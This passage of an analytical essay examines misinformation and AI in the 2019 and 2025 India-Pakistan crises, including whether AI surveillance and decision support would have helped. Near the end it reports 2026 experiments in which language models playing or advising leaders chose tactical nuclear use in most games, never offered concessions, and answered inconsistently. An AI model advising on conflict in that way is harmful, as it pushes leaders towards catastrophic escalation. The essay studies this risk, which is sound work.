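Pakistan announced India's air strike before India did. The Wire's *India's 'Non-Military Pre-Emptive' Strike on Pakistan* puts Ghafoor's first tweet at 5.12 a.m. Indian time, less than two hours after the first bomb. According to ThePrint, unnamed Indian officials began to talk after 8 a.m., and Gokhale read his statement just before noon. India was officially silent for six to seven hours after the news broke, and by then Pakistan's photographs of the site had spread widely. Even after the statement, reporters were not sure which Balakot Gokhale meant. ORF, an Indian think tank, reports that the Indian government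 took over five hours the next day to confirm the air battle and the pilot's capture.

For about eight hours after the first bomb, India gave no public signal that the strike was meant to be limited. The delay may have mattered because Pakistan's leaders spent that morning considering how to respond. It probably did not mislead them about the damage, since they could send their own people to look. India had spent more than a week preparing the raid, so it could have written a statement in advance.

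### Did falsehood push leaders towards force?

Experts told the Los Angeles Times that fake news had helped bring the two countries close to war. The argument is that false and gory images made people angrier, television repeated them, and a government facing an election found it harder to show restraint. Mastoor, who works at a research institute in Islamabad, goes further and blames Modi for spreading fake news that brought the countries to the verge of war. But the three waves of false stories in her study concern the Balakot strike, the F-16s and later firing across the Line of Control. They all came after India's bombing, so they cannot explain India's decision to bomb.

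The timing also fits poorly with the broader argument. India had a military option within hours of the Pulwama bombing and a target within four days. Fakes circulated during those four days and may have added to the pressure. But the deaths of 40 men and the election were real, and Ruser attributes the pressure on Modi to the election. Pakistan's leaders retaliated even though they were telling the world that India had hit only trees.

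Sadanand Dhume, of the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times the opposite. He said both governments could "declare victory to their people and go home" because most people in each country believed their own side's version. Indians could believe that their air force had killed hundreds of militants and shot down an F-16, while Pakistanis could believe that India had missed its target and then lost two jets.

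This fits the end of the crisis better than the beginning, though not perfectly. India announced on 27 February that it had shot down a Pakistani aircraft, yet it reportedly threatened missile strikes that same evening, so the claimed success did not satisfy its leaders while Pakistan held the Indian pilot. Not everyone in India believed the official version either, and several opposition leaders demanded proof of the deaths at Balakot.

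Records of what Indian ministers discussed between 14 and 28 February would help decide between the two arguments. Requests for a larger strike after particular false stories spread would support the first argument. If ministers cited the supposed deaths or the F-16 as reasons to stop, that would support Dhume. It would also help to know whether they believed the claims. Without such records, any answer is an inference. The most likely answer is that false information had little effect on the decision to strike and made it somewhat easier to stop.

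### Was AI already involved in 2019?

In an essay published by the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad (CISS), the analyst Saima Sial asserts that "AI-powered disinformation campaigns" intensified the 2019 crisis. She cites no source and names no AI-made picture, video or recording from that year. Fact-checkers found old footage, video game footage, wrong captions and altered photographs, and none of the accounts above attributes any of these fakes to AI.

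An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes an organised Pakistani manipulation campaign that used verified and obscure accounts to accuse Modi of exploiting Pulwama for votes. People can run such accounts without AI.

Sial also writes that algorithms amplified false claims. This is more plausible than the unsupported claim that AI generated disinformation in 2019, because Facebook and Twitter used machine learning to choose what people saw. But it remains untested. Sial does not measure the effect, and much of the material travelled through WhatsApp, where people forward messages themselves.

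Her essay includes a more worrying case from 2008, when a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened military action in a call to Pakistan's president after the Mumbai attacks. A fake that reaches a leader directly can influence decisions without first swaying public opinion, and voice cloning would make such a call easier to fake today.

### What AI added in May 2025

By the May 2025 conflict, AI-made fakes were common. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by ISD, which monitors extremism and disinformation, compared such fakes on X (formerly Twitter) with false claims that used no AI. The most successful fake ISD found was real footage from 2024, altered to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets.

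| False post on X | Made with AI? | Views | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani spokesman admits losing two jets | Yes | 824,800 | None |
| Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" | Yes | 793,300 | Within a day |
| Philadelphia plane crash shown as an attack on Karachi port | No | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Video-game clip from a Pakistani government account | No | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
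| Text claiming that Karachi port was "in ashes" | No | 2 million | None |

ISD selected posts with high engagement, so these figures don't show how common each type was, but the older methods reached more people. Nabiya Khan gives a wider count in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (2025), based on a study of 1,200 posts across several platforms. Of 437 misleading posts on X, 73 (about one in six) had a Community Note. She does not say how many of the 437 involved AI.

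AI made fact-checking harder. In 2019 fact-checkers could often search for a picture's original, but a newly generated image has none. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes how Indian fact-checkers at BOOM tested videos of Modi and two of his ministers by running the audio through several programs that detect synthetic speech. Many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether stories were true, and it often gave wrong or outdated answers. BASIC judges that the Indian government's fact-checking has improved since 2019 but still cannot keep up with viral posts.

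India had also learned from its silence over Balakot. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India quickly released video and satellite images of the strikes on 7 May. BOOM's managing editor, Jency Jacob, told the Reuters Institute that this satisfied Indian audiences, who at first felt little need to invent material. But on 8 May false stories surged in India as well, and at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on Karachi port that never happened. India also did not acknowledge losing fighter jets until 31 May, three weeks after the ceasefire.

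None of these accounts identifies a military decision in 2025 that was based on a fake. There is some evidence that false stories did harm when the fighting stopped. Nabiya Khan reports that many Indians who had followed stories of a crushing victory could not make sense of the ceasefire, and that some of them abused the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, and his daughter until he locked his account. This partly counts against Dhume's argument. In 2019 Indians heard that their air force had already succeeded, which left little more to demand, but in 2025 they heard that their forces were inside Pakistan and still advancing, so a ceasefire looked like giving up a war that India was winning.

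## Would AI-enabled surveillance and decision support have calmed or worsened the crisis?

No published study appears to have replayed the 2019 crisis with AI added, so any judgement about how AI would have affected it is an inference from what leaders and officers did and from what analysts have since argued about AI in crises.

Sethi (2026), a nuclear specialist in New Delhi, argues in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that AI can give leaders more time to decide by quickly collecting and combining data from many sources. Sethi also warns that the same speed can raise the tempo of the fighting and push leaders to decide before they have thought through the alternatives. In the Cuban missile crisis, Sethi recalls, Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both sides time. Which effect of AI is stronger depends largely on what was using up the decision time without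 it.

### What the two militaries have

There is no public evidence that either military used AI to pick targets or advise commanders in February 2019. India created its Defence AI Council only that year.

By the May 2025 conflict, India was claiming much more for its military AI. An Indian officer said the military had used an AI targeting system with an "accuracy rate of 94 percent", according to an April 2026 essay in South Asian Voices, the Stimson Center's online magazine. The system compared live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of stored intelligence on the radio emissions, equipment and movements of Pakistani army units. Nobody outside the military appears to have tested the figure, and it is unclear whether it refers to identifying equipment, locating it or hitting it. India also said that Akashteer, an air defence network it describes as fully AI-powered, had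 stopped incoming Pakistani drones. A January 2026 essay in the same magazine repeats that claim and adds that AI targeting guided strikes on major cities, but it offers no independent evidence for either.

Since then the Indian army has drawn up a plan for using AI to process battlefield information, and India intends to launch 52 AI-based satellites within five years. In October 2026 the Indian company Sarvam announced an agreement to build AI for all three armed services, though the agreement doesn't show that any of these systems are in use yet. According to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026), the military's priorities include decision support, finding targets and combining sensor data, with humans still overseeing operational decisions.

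Less is public about Pakistan's military AI. The country's air force runs a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing, founded in 2020 or 2022 depending on the account, which works on threat recognition and electronic warfare. In February 2026 the air force held an exercise focused on AI, in which crewed aircraft operated with strike drones. None of these accounts names an AI system that Pakistan used in May 2025.

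### The night of 26 February

On the first night, faster surveillance would have helped Pakistan's leaders most by showing whether more aircraft were coming. Reliable evidence that the Mirages were flying home and no other aircraft were following would have weakened the fear that India was trying to destroy Pakistan's forces on the ground. Surveillance would have helped less in assessing the damage, because the site was on Pakistani soil and soldiers with torches could probably have learned as much as any image-recognition program.

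However, uncertainty about the damage was useful because it gave Pakistan's leaders a public reason to wait. A damage estimate at 3.30 a.m. would have removed that reason, whether or not the estimate was right.

In theory, a government detects an event, verifies it and establishes who did it, debates a response and then carries it out. The January essay in South Asian Voices makes the broader claim that AI-enabled systems "bypass these stages almost entirely". That is too strong for this night, because Pakistan spent most of its thirty hours on meetings and a deliberate second overnight wait, and better data would not have forced anyone to cut those short.

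Pakistani leaders might have chosen to respond sooner if they had expected India to move faster. In June 2025 the Indian air marshal Ashutosh Dixit said that whoever observes, orients, decides and acts fastest would win future wars. If Pakistan's government had believed India was following that principle, it would have had less reason to wait until morning.

*Marka-e-Haq One Year On* (Khan, Mir and Abbas, 2026), whose title uses Pakistan's name for the May 2025 conflict, reports a survey by CISS in Islamabad. The respondents were 59 experts based in Pakistan and selected for their knowledge: 26 in nuclear strategy, 16 in diplomacy and policy, 10 in emerging technology and 7 in conventional military affairs. They rated the chance of a major crisis with India in the next one to two years and judged whether emerging technologies stabilise deterrence. They were also asked how those technologies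 affect escalation and could choose more than one answer. Ambiguity, meaning difficulty in reading the other side's intentions and limits, was chosen by 64%, and reduced decision time by 59%.

The survey nevertheless calls reduced decision time the primary driver of escalation, based on a cross-tabulation. Of the 35 experts who chose reduced decision time, 11 (31%) rated the risk of a crisis as high, compared with 4 of the 24 (17%) who did not choose it. If three of those 11 had answered differently, the gap would have shrunk by more than half. The question also covered drones, cyber operations and surveillance, not only AI, and no Indians took part. The result is decent evidence of what Pakistani specialists fear, but weak evidence that they are right about which mechanism matters most.

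Better technology could also have made that night worse by making the Indian strike more accurate. If AI had helped Indian planners catch the suspected error in the target's height, the bombs might have hit occupied buildings. Pakistan could not then have told its public that India had struck only trees, and a response that deliberately missed its targets would have been much harder to defend at home.

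### The helicopter

In the clearest case of misidentification in the crisis, an Indian missile battery guarding the Srinagar air base shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter returning to the base at about 10.14 a.m. on 27 February. Six air force personnel on board and a civilian on the ground, Kifayat Hussain Ganie, died.

According to *India downing own helicopter* (Shukla, 2019), the air force's inquiry found two basic failures. Friendly aircraft were supposed to approach Srinagar through a narrow safe corridor, and the helicopter was outside it. Its identification system, which transmits a coded signal identifying an aircraft as friendly to Indian radars, was off. The battery could fire at targets up to 20 km away, so its crew saw only a radar blip.

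A general order from 2017 required all aircraft in the region to keep the identification system on. Unnamed sources in ThePrint's *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash was caused by friendly* say that Srinagar routinely switched it off because it interfered with civilian transmissions and could reveal aircraft to an enemy. They also say that air traffic controllers were talking to the helicopter and knew it was coming back, while the missile operators thought it was a drone. The regional command network, which tracks aircraft coming from Pakistan, had not marked the helicopter as hostile.

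A court martial later convicted the base's chief operations officer, Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury, on five of nine charges and ordered his dismissal. He had let the helicopter take off with its identification system switched off and, as Thakur reported in The Tribune, had assigned it to the battery as a target at 10.10, when it was 23 km from the base. The Hindu reported that the dismissal still needed the air chief's confirmation, which was waiting on a High Court case. In October 2019, the air chief at the time had called the loss a "big mistake", according to The Wire's *IAF Confirms Budgam Chopper Crash Was Caused by 'Friendly Fire'*.

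The loss of the helicopter is the strongest case for decision support. Air traffic controllers at the base already had the information that would have saved it. Software that combined their information with the battery's radar track on one display could have shown the operators that the aircraft they took for a drone was friendly. Such software would hardly have needed AI, and a telephone call between the controllers and the battery would also have worked.

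But an AI system can only work with the signals it receives, and that morning they were misleading. The Indian helicopter was transmitting no identification, while some of the attacking Pakistani jets were transmitting theirs. A program that relied on those signals would have treated the helicopter as suspicious and some of the attackers as harmless. The helicopter's speed would not have helped much to identify it either, because many military drones fly about as fast.

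People may also find a machine's wrong label harder to question than a colleague's guess. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. In *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Asia-Pacific Leadership Network), the analyst Sahar Khan argues that this bias is most dangerous when jamming and deception are distorting the data and commanders have only seconds to check it. The April essay in South Asian Voices cites Gaza, where Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds verifying each target that the Lavender system proposed.

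The men at Srinagar made a different mistake. If ThePrint's sources are right, they fired on the helicopter even though the command network had not classified it as hostile. A well-connected system would probably have made this loss less likely, but only if the base had also followed its own rule about identification signals.

### The missiles

Better surveillance could have tested Pakistan's claim that India had nine missiles pointed at it. It might have shown whether launchers had moved and whether they belonged to the version of the Prithvi that India had declared conventional. It might also have prevented Pakistan's false alarm that April.

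The danger is that the system could misidentify launchers. Rocket, artillery and missile units can look alike to sensors, according to the April essay in South Asian Voices. If India struck a dual-capable launcher that its software had labelled conventional, Pakistan might conclude that India had begun to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces.

If the Indian officer's 94% is the chance of identifying any one launcher correctly, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all nine right is 0.94⁹, or about 57%, which leaves a 43% chance of at least one mistake. Errors in an old database would not be independent, because one outdated entry can cause errors in every check that relies on it. The essay cites an American strike in the 2026 war with Iran that reportedly relied on outdated data and killed nearly 170 people at a school in Minab.

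A system that worked well would bring a different problem. In her APLN commentary, Sahar Khan argues that a government which thinks its rival can reliably find its airbases, command centres and missile units will worry about losing them at the start of a war, and may want to act first. Sethi extends this argument to nuclear forces, noting that mobile missiles and submarines deter because they are hard to find. If AI makes them easier to find, their owners may keep them ready to fire at short notice. During the missile scare, if each side had believed that the other was tracking its launchers minute by minute, each would have had a stronger reason to fire before losing them.

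Sethi also gives the main reason to doubt this. No attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon, and even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is a strong reason not to try. This argument is more reassuring about a deliberate first strike than about how a frightened government might interpret an ambiguous one. On that risk, Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND report which warned that AI might be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty".

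On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan. Pakistan did not fire back, although the missile was unexplained at the time. Kadidal (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reported that an Indian inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure, and that the air force dismissed them.

That restraint is encouraging, but it came in a quiet month and after a single missile. On the evening of 27 February 2019, Pakistan was expecting an attack, and the same accident could easily have looked like the first of nine missiles. Warning software would not necessarily have corrected that mistake, because a sensible design treats an incoming track as more threatening when the country is already on alert.

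### The nuclear fears

In Pompeo's disputed account, American officials needed a few hours to calm India's and Pakistan's nuclear fears. AI might have shortened that time. A program can compare new satellite images of nuclear storage sites with thousands of old ones far faster than analysts can, which could have helped officials confirm that nothing had changed.

AI-enabled surveillance can also report changes that are not there. Suppose a system watches 100 sites, none of which is preparing a weapon, and judges each one correctly 94% of the time. It will raise about six false alarms. When the real event is extremely rare, most or all of the warnings will be wrong, and in a crisis the officials who receive them already expect the worst. Faster reassurance would therefore have depended on people, probably Americans, who had time to check the alarms before passing them on.

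Neither government has proposed letting a machine decide on nuclear use, and both have said in some form that humans will keep that decision. The more realistic concern is that AI will advise the people who decide, since militaries are starting to use the language models behind chatbots. Two 2026 experiments tested how such models choose in imaginary nuclear crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. All three models were released in 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. By Payne's count, at least one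 side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games.

One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios. The result is still worrying when applied to the 2019 crisis, because in one version of the missile episode India set a deadline for the pilot's release.

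Payne's models also never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when they were losing. This result may matter more, because Pakistan's release of the pilot, whether or not it was a concession, was a unilateral gesture towards an opponent that was threatening to escalate. An adviser that behaved like Payne's models would probably not have suggested releasing him.

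A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave milder results. It asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, five times each, and varied which country the model was advising. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats far more often. When advising Pakistan, they recommended nuclear use or threats in 19.9% of answers, the second-highest rate after North Korea's. India's rate was among the three lowest. Jensen and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

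The gap between 95% of games and 2% of answers is at least partly due to the set-up. Payne's models played to win over many turns against an opponent that retaliated, and a single nuclear choice was enough for the whole game to count as nuclear use. Jensen's models answered one question at a time. Neither experiment included a human leader who could ignore the advice, so neither shows what would have happened in Islamabad or Delhi. The finding most relevant to a real crisis may be that the models' answers were inconsistent. All five answers to an identical escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of those questions a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not have known whether the model would give the same answer again.

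### Proposed remedies

Sahar Khan proposes in her APLN commentary that both militaries adopt "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences, requiring operators to get a second confirmation before engaging new kinds of target during an ambiguous alert. The proposal closely fits the Mi-17 shootdown, since the four minutes between the assignment of the target and the hit were enough time to ask air traffic control. But the officer who approved the shot already had a duty to satisfy himself that the target was hostile, so a new rule would have to specify whom to ask. A pause would also have been risky, because Pakistani jets were attacking that morning and one might have got through.

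She also suggests a dedicated channel for drone incidents, so that the two sides could quickly establish what had crossed the border and who had sent it. Of the remedies, this one would have helped least in 2019. The Srinagar operators thought they were shooting at a drone, but they would hardly have called Pakistan to check. The channel might have helped afterwards if India had blamed Pakistan for the loss of the helicopter. It is better suited to a conflict fought partly with drones, like the one in May 2025.

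The most useful proposal for the night of 26 February is an upgraded military hotline. Under the plan in the January South Asian Voices essay, the line between the two directors general of military operations would run day and night, carry data as well as speech, and connect to air force operations rooms. If either side suspected jamming or faked signals, the two would share their raw recordings within 12 hours. In 2019 India could have used such a line to tell Pakistan at 3.35 a.m. that the raid was over, instead of leaving it without a public explanation for some eight hours. That might have calmed the first night, but it would probably not have prevented retaliation. In May 2025 Pakistan retaliated even after India told its director general that the first Indian strikes were finished.

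The April essay in South Asian Voices proposes using the existing hotlines to clear up incidents quickly and having the two governments agree in advance on which kinds of target are especially sensitive. Quick clarification would have been most valuable during the missile scare, when Pakistan could have asked India directly which launchers had moved and why. But a working hotline would not have been enough by itself, because Doval's reported call that evening carried a threat and Modi did not take Imran Khan's call.

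To address the nuclear fears, Sethi recommends keeping the launch command physically disconnected from warning and decision-support systems, and possibly banning AI from drafting options for leaders. The first measure would stop a false alarm from causing a launch without human action. The second would have kept leaders from receiving advice like that generated by Payne's models. Neither would have stopped a worried official from believing a false alarm, and Sethi accepts that neither country could verify the other's compliance.
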